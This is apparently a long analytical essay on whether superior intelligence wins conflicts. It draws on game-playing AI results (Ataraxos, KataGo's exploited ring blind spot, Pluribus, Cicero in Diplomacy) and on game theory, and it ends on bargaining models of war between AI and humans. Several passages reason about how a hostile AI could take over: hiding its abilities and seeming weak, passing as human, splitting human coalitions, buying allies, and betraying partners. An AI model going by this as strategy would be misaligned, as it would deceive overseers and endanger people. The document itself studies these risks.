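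In 2025 Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, winning 15, drawing 4 and losing 1. Niemeijer could study its play between games and knew it would not adapt to his. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion, considered this a large handicap for the program. At the world championship that August, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 games against attendees. Training it cost less than $8,000, compared with an estimated $3 million or more for DeepNash.

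Counting draws as half, Ataraxos scored 85 per cent against Niemeijer, equivalent to an Elo lead of about 300 points. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* puts the chess engine Stockfish more than 800 points above the highest rating any human has reached, a lead that would give it a score of about 99 per cent. Part of the difference may be that Ataraxos isn't as good at Stratego as Stockfish is at chess. But Sokota and colleagues say that strong Stratego play needs so much randomising that competent players beat top players more often than in chess.

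Results were closer in Barrage, a shorter version of Stratego with 8 pieces a side. An early version of the program without search played 50 games against each of three top players. It beat the world's fourth-ranked player 29 to 17, the third-ranked 36 to 12, and Niemeijer, who was ranked first, 26 to 21, with the remaining games drawn. With search, it beat Niemeijer 31 to 14 with 5 draws. So the best human avoided defeat in 19 of 50 games against a clearly superhuman opponent, and would have had a real chance in a conflict that went like a single game of Barrage.

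Players said that Ataraxos's pieces were hard to read, that it used bluffs humans consider too risky, and that it seemed "preternaturally lucky". Hidden information gave the better player more ways to deceive but also let the weaker one win more often. The matches don't show how large a material disadvantage the better player could overcome, because neither Libratus nor Ataraxos gave its opponents extra chips or pieces.

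### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

A program can beat every rival it meets and still be highly exploitable. Researchers can measure exploitability exactly only in fairly small games. In limit hold'em, where bet sizes are fixed, a perfect opponent could win only about 0.001 big blinds per hand from the program Cepheus. In larger games, researchers have to search for weaknesses, and a program's winning record is a poor guide to what they will find. *DeepStack* describes two strong poker programs, Act1 and Slumbot, that were almost even when they played each other. By one test, Slumbot was more exploitable than Act1 by 1.3 big blinds per hand, which is more than the 0.75 a player loses by folding every hand.

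Go has no hidden information, but it provides the best-known case of a superhuman program with a serious weakness. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned mostly by playing against itself. In theory, an idealised form of self-play converges on an equilibrium strategy, which no opponent can exploit. Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested how close KataGo had come to such a strategy in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022).

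The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, against a frozen copy of KataGo. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies, which gave it a very good model of its opponent. The first adversary tricked KataGo into ending the game early, but it worked only when KataGo searched little or not at all, and a simple rule stopped it. The researchers then trained another adversary against KataGo with this rule added, using about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won 97 per cent of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best humans. When KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good consumer hardware, the adversary still won 72 per cent.

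The adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. A human can see the danger easily, and the adversary loses to amateurs.

Amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs. Which player has the cognitive advantage therefore depends on the opponent, whereas the claim that the smarter side must win assumes that players can be ranked from less to more capable.

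Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert among the paper's co-authors, learned the trick from the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help. Pelrine won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. In the odds games with Leela, a large advantage in skill made up for missing pieces, whereas Pelrine, who was much weaker than KataGo in ordinary games, overcame the handicap by knowing one weakness.

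This is encouraging for the weaker side, but the flaw was hard to find. KataGo had been public since 2019 and Go enthusiasts and professionals had used it for years, yet as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the flaw until they searched for it by computer. They also needed a copy of KataGo they could consult without limit. Without retraining, their adversary won only 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero, another superhuman Go program, and 3.5 per cent against a third, ELF OpenGo. Pelrine also beat Leela Zero, so a person who understood the idea could apply it to a program the adversary had never trained against. Humans facing a hostile AI might not have a copy to practise on, though a related public system could help.

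To exploit a blind spot, an opponent also has to be able to reach a position that exposes it. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* shows a blocked position that any beginner can see is a draw, but that Stockfish rates as winning for the side with extra pieces. Stockfish still beats every human because such positions are rare. The author argues that an AI better than people at nearly everything could likewise take over despite a few odd failures.

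### Attempts to repair KataGo

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games, at first 0.08 per cent, from positions in which the attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped working, but it worked again after further training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then attacked newer versions of KataGo and tried two defences of their own. They alternately trained an attacker and a defender for nine rounds, and they built a new Go program on a transformer, a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's type was causing the weakness. The table shows how often new or retrained attackers won.

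| Defence | Positions the defender searched per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Training on attack positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| The same, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same, December 2023, against a different trick | 512 | 91% |
| The same, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, against an attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |
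| Nine rounds, against the same separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

Most of these attacks were variations on the ring. In the other trick, KataGo needlessly gave away two stones, and the rules then forbade it to recapture. The defences helped. The undefended KataGo had lost 97 per cent of games to the original ring attack at 4,096 positions, so 4 per cent is a large improvement, and attackers generally had to use more computing power. But every defended system still lost often to at least one opponent, even at strengths where it would normally match or beat the best humans.

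Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only against itself is unlikely to explore unusual positions. Wang and colleagues suggest that training against a varied population of opponents might help. DeepMind did this with AlphaStar, its program for the video game StarCraft II, but it takes more computing power.

The same method could work against people. Leela's odds networks trained against imitations of human players, much as the adversary trained against KataGo, and they too won games that ordinary engines lost. An AI with a good enough imitation of its human opponents could look for their blind spots in private. But people learn faster than KataGo once they have seen a trick, as Go players did with the ring.

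### Opponents that learn during the conflict

In all of these experiments, the adversary trained against a fixed version of KataGo. A real opponent might change its play after the first loss, and the Go results suggest that this would help a lot. In the nine-round experiment, each new defender quickly learned to beat the latest attacker more than 95 per cent of the time. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to stop them, so if KataGo had kept updating, the attacker would have been slower to adapt. Tseng and colleagues propose defences that would keep learning in this way while attackers search for weaknesses.

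Libratus relied on a simplified version of poker that included only certain bet sizes, and the professionals looked for others that it handled badly. Each night the program used their bets to select what to fix, picking opening-round bet sizes that they had used often and that were far from those already in its simplified version. It calculated replies close to equilibrium play and added those it had finished by morning. Brown and Sandholm note that these repairs work against every opponent.

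A system that learned during a conflict would probably be harder to beat with one trick than KataGo was, but it could still have the same kind of weakness. Repairs to KataGo blocked particular versions of the attack and left others open. Learning also requires surviving the first attack. Libratus had 20 days to learn, and it lost only chips when it lost a hand. KataGo usually did not detect the danger until it was too late to save its ring of stones. If the first such loss ended a conflict, the system could not learn from it.

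How quickly a system learns from a single example may matter more than how well it plays. Beginners can avoid the ring attack after one explanation, whereas KataGo still lost to new versions of it after training on many examples. An AI that could reason about the attack as a beginner does might learn to stop every version at once. The Go experiments can't show whether it would, because KataGo can't learn from explanations.

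Learning about the opponent brings back the risk from Kuhn poker. A player could avoid bluffing for a while, wait for the opponent to adapt, and then exploit the change. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (Milec, Kovařík and Lisý, 2025) studies a way to limit the damage. The player assumes that with probability $p$ the opponent will behave as the opponent model predicts, and that otherwise it faces the worst possible opponent. It chooses the best strategy for that mixture. At $p = 0$ this is equilibrium play, and at $p = 1$ the player relies entirely on the model. In poker and Battleship, the paper's algorithm more than doubled the gains against opponents whose mistakes came too late in the game for earlier methods to consider.

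They also describe an older rule by Ganzfried and Sandholm for repeated games, in which a player risks no more than it has already gained from the opponent's mistakes. This preserves the minimax guarantee over the whole series. But in the first round the player has not yet gained anything to risk, so the rule doesn't help in a conflict that the first exchange decides.

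## Why a third player removes the guarantee

With three players, two can gain together at the expense of the third, so an equilibrium strategy no longer has the minimax guarantee. In a small example, Players 1 and 2 each choose left or right without seeing the other's choice. Player 3 makes no choice and loses whatever the other two win. The table gives the payoffs to Players 1, 2 and 3, in that order.

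| | Player 2 goes left | Player 2 goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 goes left | 2, 1, −3 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Player 1 goes right | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 2, −3 |

Both players going left is an equilibrium, since neither gains by switching alone, and so is both going right. Player 1 gets 2 in the first and 1 in the second. In a third equilibrium, Player 1 goes left two thirds of the time, Player 2 goes left one third of the time, and each averages 2/3. So the game has no single value that good play guarantees. The players can also get nothing even though each plays an equilibrium strategy, which happens if Player 1 goes left and Player 2 goes right. Being more intelligent doesn't solve this for Player 1, because the right choice depends on which equilibrium Player 2 has in mind.

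Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019), illustrate the problem with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a spot on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Every evenly spaced arrangement is an equilibrium, and there are infinitely many. If each player works out an equilibrium separately, they will almost never end up evenly spaced. Three-player games are also hard to solve. Adding a dummy like Player 3 turns any two-player game into a three-player zero-sum one, so three-player games are at least as hard as two-player games with partly shared interests, for which researchers know no fast general method.

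A player can still guarantee itself what it would get if all the others combined against it, because a perfectly coordinated group counts as one opponent. This is the only guarantee left, and it may be very small.

### Two votes out of three

Three players, A, B and C, divide a prize of 100 by majority vote, so any two of them can impose a split. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern analysed a version of this game in 1944, in the book that founded game theory.

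Suppose the players get $x_A$, $x_B$ and $x_C$, which add up to 100. If $x_A$ is more than zero, B and C can vote for a new division that gives A nothing and each of them $x_A/2$ more than before. The same goes for any other player who gets something, and somebody always does, so whatever the division, some pair can overturn it. For example, if A and B agree on 50 each, C can offer B 60 and keep 40. A now has nothing and can offer C 50. Where the bargaining stops therefore depends on deadlines, habits and trust.

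Even if A is by far the most capable of the three, it still has only one vote. If B and C agree to take 50 each and stick to it, A gets nothing however well it argues, so A can't guarantee itself anything. If every pair were equally likely to form and the winning pair split the prize evenly, each player would average 33. If A could always talk its way into the winning pair, it would average 50, and it could get more only if its partner accepted less than the third player was willing to offer.

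Ability can even count against A if it makes other players expect A to cheat them. If B thinks that A will keep its word with probability $t$, an offer of $x$ from A is worth only $tx$ to B. At $t = 0.6$, A has to offer more than 83 to beat a reliable offer of 50 from C.

A material advantage may not help either. If A has 49 votes, B has 26 and C has 25, any two players can form a majority, so A's extra votes give it no more power than the others. With 51 votes, A would have a majority alone. A rising power is therefore most exposed shortly before it outweighs all the others combined, and until then it has a reason to look weak.

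### Poker, where nobody may combine

Brown and Sandholm's program Pluribus plays six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, a game in which no theorem guarantees that its methods will work. It learned from scratch by playing against copies of itself. After each practice hand, it calculated how much more or less one player would have won with each alternative action, using its knowledge of all the copies' strategies. It kept running totals of these differences, known as regrets, and chose actions with higher totals more often. The training took eight days on one server and cost about $144 in rented computing.

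With six players, this procedure is not guaranteed to converge on an equilibrium, and Brown and Sandholm aimed only to build a program that consistently beat strong humans.

During a game, Pluribus also searched a few moves ahead. Beyond that point, the search let each player continue with either the strategy from training or a version of it that leaned towards folding, calling or raising. This discouraged plans that worked only if nobody adjusted to them. Before acting on its actual cards, Pluribus calculated what it would do with every hand it could be holding, so that its bets revealed little about its cards.

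Thirteen professionals, each with more than $1 million in poker winnings, took turns in the other five seats. Over 10,000 hands, Pluribus won an average of 0.048 big blinds per hand, with a standard error of 0.025, after a correction for luck. This is about a third of Libratus's margin in the two-player game, though the two formats are too different for a close comparison. In another test, three professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. They lost an average of 0.023 big blinds per hand, according to Facebook AI (2019), which worked on Pluribus with Carnegie Mellon University. Linus Loeliger, whom many consider the best player in the world at this format, lost only 0.005, with a standard error of 0.010, so his result was indistinguishable from breaking even.

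The poker results provide almost no evidence about coalitions, because poker forbids collusion and the organisers asked the players not to try it. In the paper's supplement, Brown and Sandholm say they made no effort to hide which player was Pluribus. Its five human opponents could therefore have signalled their cards to one another, leaving Pluribus without information that all of them had. Facebook AI similarly warns that poker offers little chance to communicate or collude, and that existing self-play methods fail in some very simple coordination games.

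Six-player poker also involves fewer players than it seems to, because most fold early and leave two to finish the hand. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) chose Liar's Poker because everyone stays in until the end. Each player gets a few hidden digits, and players take turns either raising a bid on how many times a digit appears across all the hands or challenging the last bid. The final bidder wins one unit from each other player if the bid was right and loses one to each if it was wrong.

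Their program, Solly, played 100 hands of a reduced version with three digits each against two people who had played for high stakes on Wall Street in the 1980s and 1990s. It won 54 per cent of the hands and gained 0.17 units per hand, with a standard error of 0.15. Dewey and colleagues call this elite human play, which seems fair, but the result is not evidence that Solly was better than its opponents.

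They also trained a program to exploit two fixed copies of Solly. It gained about 0.25 units per round out of a possible 2, compared with about 0.12 out of a possible 1 in the two-player version, so by this measure the third player hardly changed how exploitable Solly was. But the exploiter worked alone against two players that weren't helping each other. Two exploiters working together against one Solly would be a much better test of what a coalition can do.

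The Chinese card game *dou dizhu* does have a coalition. One player, the landlord, gets a larger hand and plays against two peasants. A side wins when one of its players is the first to run out of cards. A program that Sokota and colleagues built with the methods behind Ataraxos, their Stratego system, beat the two best earlier programs, but its opponents were not human. The rules also fix the sides, so the landlord can't recruit a peasant and the peasants can't betray each other. That makes the game a contest between two sides. The peasants can't show each other their cards, so they have to cooperate through the cards they play. Human allies face a similar handicap whenever they can't share everything they know, and copies of one AI might overcome it more easily.

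### Cicero and the need for allies

In Diplomacy, players choose their own allies. Seven players each control a European power just before the First World War and compete for territories called supply centres. A player who holds a majority of them wins. Each turn, the players negotiate privately in pairs and then all reveal their moves at once. Promises aren't binding. Because one player's units can support another's, and the powers start out roughly equal, few players make much progress without help.

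*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, describes an earlier program that learned through self-play to play a version of the game without talking. It was superhuman in two-player versions but did poorly in games with several humans, because its play didn't fit what they expected of an ally. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that the poker program Pluribus succeeded with pure self-play because poker players have few opportunities to cooperate.

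Their own system, Cicero, starts by predicting what everyone else will do. It assumes that each player $i$ picks a strategy $\pi_i$ to maximise

$$U_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) = u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i)$$

Here $u_i$ is the player's expected result given the others' strategies $\pi_{-i}$, and $\tau_i$ is an imitation of how humans have played in similar positions after similar conversations. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far $\pi_i$ departs from $\tau_i$. Lowering $\lambda$ moves the prediction away from typical human behaviour and towards whatever serves the player best. The resulting model covers all six opponents at once and changes with what they say.

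Cicero then plans its best reply. A language model trained on 40,408 human games with dialogue writes messages to match the plan, and filters remove those that make no sense, contradict the plan or reveal too much to an enemy. The messages were largely honest because they described moves Cicero planned to make at the time.

Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league, with five minutes for negotiation each turn. Its average score was 25.8 per cent, compared with 12.4 per cent for its 82 opponents. An equal share would be about 14 per cent. It came second among the 19 participants who played at least five games. The organisers didn't tell the opponents that they were playing an AI, and none of them said during a game that they suspected it.

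### Talking or tactics

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) asked in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* whether Cicero owed this success to its negotiating. They ran 180 games between copies of Cicero in which three of the seven copies could send messages. Depending on the game, those three sent ordinary English, bare statements about moves, or random messages from old games. The more useful of the first two kinds gained a player 0.2 more supply centres than random messages did (95 per cent interval −0.5 to 0.9). Playing as France instead of Russia gained a player 2.8. Copies of the same program can predict one another well and may have little to tell each other, so the result might not apply to talks with humans.

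Wongkamjan and colleagues then ran 24 games with human players, who knew that computers were taking part but not in which seats. Cicero won 20 of the games. Copies of it held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 if every seat had had the same chance. The researchers conclude that Cicero's strategy is probably superhuman.

To measure persuasion, the researchers recorded the moves each player planned before the talks and checked whether the player then switched to a move that somebody had suggested. The table shows how often such suggestions worked.

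| Who made the suggestion | To a human | To Cicero |
|---|---|---|
| A human | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Cicero | 10.9% | 7.0% |

Humans were about twice as persuasive as Cicero when talking to other humans. They also got better at spotting Cicero as a game went on, and by the end their guesses scored 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They said that about 5 per cent of the messages they sent to Cicero were deliberate lies, compared with 2 per cent of those they sent one another. They suspected that 14.4 per cent of Cicero's messages were lies, twice the rate for human messages. Yet Cicero seems to have broken its word less often than they did, though this comparison is unreliable because about half of the broken promises the software flagged were false alarms.

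The humans often recognised Cicero, distrusted it and lied to it, but they usually lost anyway. This is some evidence that better tactics can make up for weaker diplomacy. But each game had only two to four humans, and Cicero played at least three of the seven seats, so the humans never got to team up against a lone AI.

### Language models at the table

General-purpose language models can also play Diplomacy, and two 2025 studies found that negotiation removed much of the stronger models' advantage. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, each model played 20 games as France against the same opponents. OpenAI's o3 outscored Moonshot's Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points when nobody could negotiate but by only 0.65 when everybody could, a gap that could be due to chance. The paper suggests that o3 played better when it had no agreements to honour. In *SPIN-Bench*, OpenAI's earlier model o1 ended with far fewer supply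 centres when the players could talk, whereas DeepSeek-R1 lost little. Nearly all the models' messages matched their stated objectives, which suggests that they seldom bluffed.

Twenty games per model are too few to show that negotiation caused o3's lead to shrink. These models are also well behind today's, and they mostly played other models. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) points out that studies of this kind tend to report final scores with little analysis of the conversations. *Cooperate to Compete* (2026) compared humans with language-model agents in another conquest game with negotiation. The two groups differed in how aggressively they bargained and in how evenly their deals divided support.

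None of this work shows that any system is superhuman at Diplomacy with negotiation. Cicero is the strongest candidate, but it came second in its league and persuaded people half as often as human players did. A current language model combined with a planner like Cicero's might well beat the best human players, but that would have to be tested.

### Holding a coalition together

Coalitions seem to help humans, who could unite against an AI that was gaining an advantage. In the majority game, B and C need only agree with each other and stop listening to A. In Diplomacy, everyone can see from the board who is close to winning, and the other players have a reason to stop them.

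The other players can combine against a leader only if they notice it in time. A cognitive advantage may be harder to see than a lead in supply centres in Diplomacy, and an AI that understood the majority game would avoid looking like the leader while the others could still outvote it. Cicero passed as human for 40 games when nobody was looking for a computer. Players told to expect one were much better at spotting it, but they were reading messages from a small 2022 language model, and today's models write far more convincingly.

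A coalition also has to stay together. In the majority game, a skilled negotiator needs to win over only B or C, and it can promise each of them different things in private. If six allies must all stay loyal, and each does so independently with a probability of 0.9, the chance that all six do is $0.9^6$, or about 53 per cent. This is a pessimistic case, because large coalitions can often survive losing a member or two. But Cortés conquered the Aztec empire largely with local allies, which shows how much an outsider can gain from existing quarrels.

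Cicero's weak persuasion is a poor guide to how well a future AI would do this. Its planner judged messages only by their effect on the current turn's moves and could not predict how they would affect a relationship several turns later. Cicero therefore could not have cultivated an ally for ten turns in order to betray them on the eleventh, which good human players do. But an AI with a reputation for such betrayals would have to offer each new ally more, as A does when B doubts its word.

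The experiments also didn't test the situation that matters most here, in which humans know which player is the AI and can combine against it. Pluribus's opponents knew which player it was but weren't allowed to cooperate, and Cicero's league opponents didn't know that one of the players was an AI, though they could form alliances. A closer test would seat six humans with one AI at a Diplomacy board, tell them from the start which power the AI was playing, and pay all six if any human won.

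A Diplomacy player gains nothing when another human wins instead of the AI Cicero, and so has no reason to prefer human allies. People fighting an AI for survival would have a strong reason to side with each other, although other AI systems might join either side. But the AI would also have more to bargain with than Cicero, which could offer only help on the board. It could offer money, medicine or weapons, and some people might accept even if they expected it to turn on them later.

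## Conflicts in which both sides can lose

In the game of Chicken, two drivers, A and B, race towards each other, and each chooses whether to swerve or go straight. This is a non-zero-sum conflict, because a crash is the worst result for both. The table gives their payoffs, with A's first.

| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| A swerves | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A goes straight | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

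If the drivers choose at the same moment and neither has a reputation for giving way, the natural equilibrium is for each to swerve half the time. Against an opponent who does this, swerving earns 3 or 1 with equal probability and going straight earns 4 or 0, so either choice averages 2. Both drivers go straight, and crash, in a quarter of their games.

Suppose A now gets much faster reflexes and can see B's move before choosing. If B knows this, B goes straight. A can then swerve and get 1 or crash and get 0, so A swerves and B gets 4. A's faster reflexes have reduced its payoff from 2 to 1. A might threaten to go straight whatever B does, but B has no reason to believe that A would choose to crash.

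How much A loses from having faster reflexes depends on what it could have expected without them. Chicken has two other equilibria, in which one driver always swerves and the other always goes straight. If A would have been the one to swerve, it loses nothing.

By contrast, matching pennies is a zero-sum game. A and B each show one side of a coin, and A wins $1 from B if the sides match and loses $1 to B if they differ. If both choose at random, they break even on average. If A can see B's coin before choosing, A wins every time, and B can't prevent this even after finding out that A can see the coin.

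Two-player chess, Go, poker and Stratego are zero-sum, so A's problem in Chicken could not have appeared in AI's record in those games. The earlier assumption was that choosing better never lowers a side's chances if its opponents' conduct stays the same. A's problem does not contradict this, because in Chicken B changes its conduct in response to A's improvement.

### What information is worth

Someone making a decision alone can't lose by learning more, because they can ignore what they learn. Lehrer and Rosenberg (2003), in *Information and Its Value in Zero-Sum Repeated Games*, note that extra information can't hurt a player in a zero-sum game either. The player keeps all its old strategies and gains new ones that use the information, so the payoff it can guarantee itself can't fall. By the minimax theorem, this is also its equilibrium payoff. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2021), in *Comparison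 of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games and a Partial Converse*, extend this result to a broad class of zero-sum games, including many in which moves and observations vary continuously.

In other games, information can hurt everyone. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel give an example from Bassan and colleagues, in which somebody draws a card that is equally likely to be red or black. Player 1 names a colour aloud, and then Player 2 names one. If they name the same colour, each gets $2. If they name different colours, the one who is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing.

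When neither player has seen the card, Player 2 names the colour that Player 1 didn't, and each averages $3. When both have seen it, both name the right colour because the wrong one pays nothing, and each gets $2.

*Positive value of information in games*, by Bassan and colleagues, also gives a condition under which more information benefits every player. Roughly, the informed players must have an outcome available that is best for all of them at once. Such outcomes are common among teammates but rare among opponents.

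### When weakness helps

A player can also do worse by becoming more capable. *I'd Rather Stay Stupid* (Seeman, 2013) describes a version of Chicken in which two players need a large number factored. A player who factors it gets 1, and a player who leaves it to the other gets 3, but if neither factors it, both lose 10. Player 1 has an ordinary computer that can't factor the number, and Player 2 has a quantum computer that can. In the only equilibrium, Player 2 factors the number and Player 1 gets 3. If Player 1 accepted a free quantum computer, Player 2 could refuse to factor the number, and Player 1 might end up factoring it and getting only 1.

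The old result is still possible with the free computer, so Player 1 might still get 3. In Seeman's next example, a subsidy rules out the original result. Without the subsidy, Player 1 gets 3 in the only equilibrium. When Player 1 is offered a subsidy of 2 for choosing one of its moves, that move becomes its best one whatever Player 2 does. Player 2 therefore changes its own move, and Player 1 ends up with 0, even counting the subsidy.

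Seeman proves that in two-player games where the payoffs always add up to the same total, raising a player's payoff for every combination of moves can't leave that player worse off in equilibrium, whatever happens to the other player's payoffs.

Seeman uses the same idea to explain free riding. Two students share an assignment of ten questions, each depending on the answer to the one before, and they can't exchange work before the deadline. Each gets a point for every question that either of them solves. Each question takes the stronger student effort worth 0.1 points. The first seven take the weaker student the same effort, but the last three take effort worth 1.1 points each, which is more than a question is worth. So the stronger student does all ten and gets 9, while the weaker student does nothing and gets 10. If the weaker student improved, either of them might end up doing the work.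 Seeman argues that this gives people a reason to seem less able than they are.

Thomas Schelling, an economist who spent several years in foreign-aid and military negotiations around 1950, had already seen why limits can help. In Chicken, a driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver must swerve to avoid a crash. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling quotes his own early statement of the idea: "in bargaining, weakness is often strength, freedom may be freedom to capitulate".

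The best-known theorem on the subject comes from Gilboa and Samet's *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality: The Tyranny of the Weak* (1989). In the theorem, two players repeat a game forever, and only their long-run results count. The weak player is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Its current state determines its move, and the moves it sees determine its next state. The strong player has no limits on its reasoning.

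The theorem also requires that the automaton can get from any of its states to any other. Fortnow and Whang explain in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players* that this rules out "vengeful" automata, which punish a single early move forever.

Under these conditions, the strong player has a dominant strategy, one that does at least as well as any other against every such automaton. In effect, it learns which automaton it faces and then plays the best reply. But the weak player can exploit this by choosing an automaton to which the best reply favors the weak player. In repeated Chicken, it could choose the simplest automaton, which has one state and always goes straight. The strong player learns this and swerves from then on, getting 1 a round while the automaton gets 4. Gilboa and Samet found that in a repeated zero-sum game, by contrast, the strong player can push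 any finite automaton down to the payoff that the automaton can guarantee itself.

Learning which automaton one faces can take an extremely long time. Fortnow and Whang show this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate. Their automaton works like a combination lock. It defects until the other player makes a particular sequence of moves, then cooperates for as long as the other player defects. If the automaton has 31 states, the sequence has 30 moves. Whatever method the strong player uses to search for the sequence, some automaton of this size will keep defecting for about the first billion rounds. In matching pennies, the strong player can learn to beat the automaton in far fewer rounds, because the automaton has no reward to withhold.

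A war does not repeat forever, and a single disaster for both sides may end it. A strong player would therefore have to find out how stubborn its opponent was without pushing it so far that both lost. Humans might get better terms from an AI if they clearly could not back down, for example because any government that made a concession would fall. This would help only if the AI wanted something from them and could not safely disable them before they reacted.

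### Hiding ability and committing first

A capable player can avoid much of this trouble by hiding what it knows. Seeman cites a result by Abraham Neyman that new information can't lower a player's equilibrium payoff if the others don't know about it. In Chicken, if B doesn't know that A can see its move, B still swerves half the time. A goes straight when B swerves and swerves when B goes straight, so A averages 2.5 instead of 2. B also averages 2.5, because they never crash.

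A has to keep the secret quite well, though. Suppose B thinks there is a probability $s$ that A can see its move. If A can see it, B gets 4 by going straight and 1 by swerving, so going straight gains it 3. If A can't see it, B loses at most 1 by going straight, which happens when A goes straight too. So B should go straight whenever $3s > 1 - s$, or $s > 1/4$. A then gets at most 1, even if it can't see B's move.

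An AI with a reputation for reading people's intentions could suffer in this way whether or not it deserved the reputation. Like Seeman's students, it would have a reason to seem slower and less perceptive than it was. Pretending would make its abilities harder for humans to judge, which increases the risk of war for reasons given below.

The capable player can also commit first. If A can fix its move before B does, and B can see this, A gets the 4. A faster player should be good at this, and one that understood the game would know when to do it. But B has to believe that A can't change course, which is harder to believe of a very clever machine that may have left itself a way out than of a car without a steering wheel.

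Trying to commit first is also dangerous, because if both drivers throw out their steering wheels at the same moment, they crash. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, contains a related warning that players can crash if they choose at random or aim for different equilibria. The danger of committing simultaneously would be greatest between two equally fast players, so it may be a bigger problem between rival AIs than between an AI and humans.

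The results on weakness show only that greater ability can backfire when the other side knows about it and can respond, not that weakness is an advantage in general. *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time* (2009) analyses a game in which the discount rate can stand for computing power. If one player always has more computing power, there are equilibria in which that player wins.

### How much a likely winner can demand

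Wars destroy things that both sides want, so even a side that expects to win might do better by making a deal. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) shows that under very broad conditions there is some settlement that both sides would prefer to a risky and destructive fight. He tries to explain why they sometimes fail to reach it.

Let the value of everything in dispute be 1, and let $x$ be the share that goes to the AI. If there is a war, the AI wins everything with probability $p$. Fighting costs the AI $c_A$ and humans $c_H$, whoever wins. War is then worth $p - c_A$ to the AI and $1 - p - c_H$ to humans, so both sides prefer a deal if

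$$p - c_A < x < p + c_H$$

If the AI has a 0.8 chance of winning, and the losses from fighting would be 0.1 for the AI and 0.15 for humans, war is worth 0.70 to the AI and 0.05 to humans. Any deal that gives the AI between 0.70 and 0.95 is better for both than war. The width of this range, 0.25, equals the total losses from fighting. The table shows how the range moves as the AI's chance of winning changes and the losses stay the same.

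| AI's chance of winning | Least the AI will accept | Most humans will concede |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| 0.9 | 0.80 | everything |

Greater capability therefore gets the AI a larger share, but not necessarily everything. Where the deal falls within the range depends on bargaining. In the third case, if the AI could commit to a final offer, it could demand just under 0.95, leaving humans barely better off than if they had fought. If humans could commit first, the AI would get little more than 0.70.

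The model is less reassuring if the AI is very powerful. Humans can hold out for at most $1 - p + c_A$. If the AI were certain to win, that would be only $c_A$, the AI's own cost of fighting. If fighting would cost the AI a thousandth of the total, it would never need to leave humans more than a thousandth. That might still be a great deal of wealth if the total were large enough. But a bargain like this requires something the two sides can divide, and human survival can't be divided into shares.

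The figures also depend on both sides agreeing on the AI's chance of winning. If the AI correctly puts its chance at 0.8 but humans put it at 0.5, they will concede at most 0.65. The AI expects 0.70 from fighting, so war follows. In general, the bargaining range disappears when the AI's estimate of its chances exceeds the humans' estimate by more than the two sides' combined losses from war. Here the estimates differ by 0.3 and the combined losses are 0.25.

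In this example, the AI is right about the odds but still does worse than it could have, since any deal that well-informed humans would sign would have given it more than 0.70. Its better judgement doesn't help unless it can convince the humans. Telling them may not work, because a weak AI would also claim to be strong. The AI could prove its strength by revealing, say, which power grids it can shut down, but humans would then fix the weaknesses. This is why, in Fearon's account, rational sides may not share what they know.

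Mistakes in the other direction tend to prevent war. If humans believed the AI had a 0.9 chance of winning, they would concede everything rather than fight. An AI that wanted a good deal might therefore try to look stronger than it was, while one that needed time to grow would try to look weaker.

### Why AI and humans might fail to agree

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Goldstein (2025) applies Fearon's model to AI systems with roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with ours. The two main causes of war in the model are disagreement about the odds of winning and the inability to make binding promises. Goldstein argues that both are especially likely between AI and humans.

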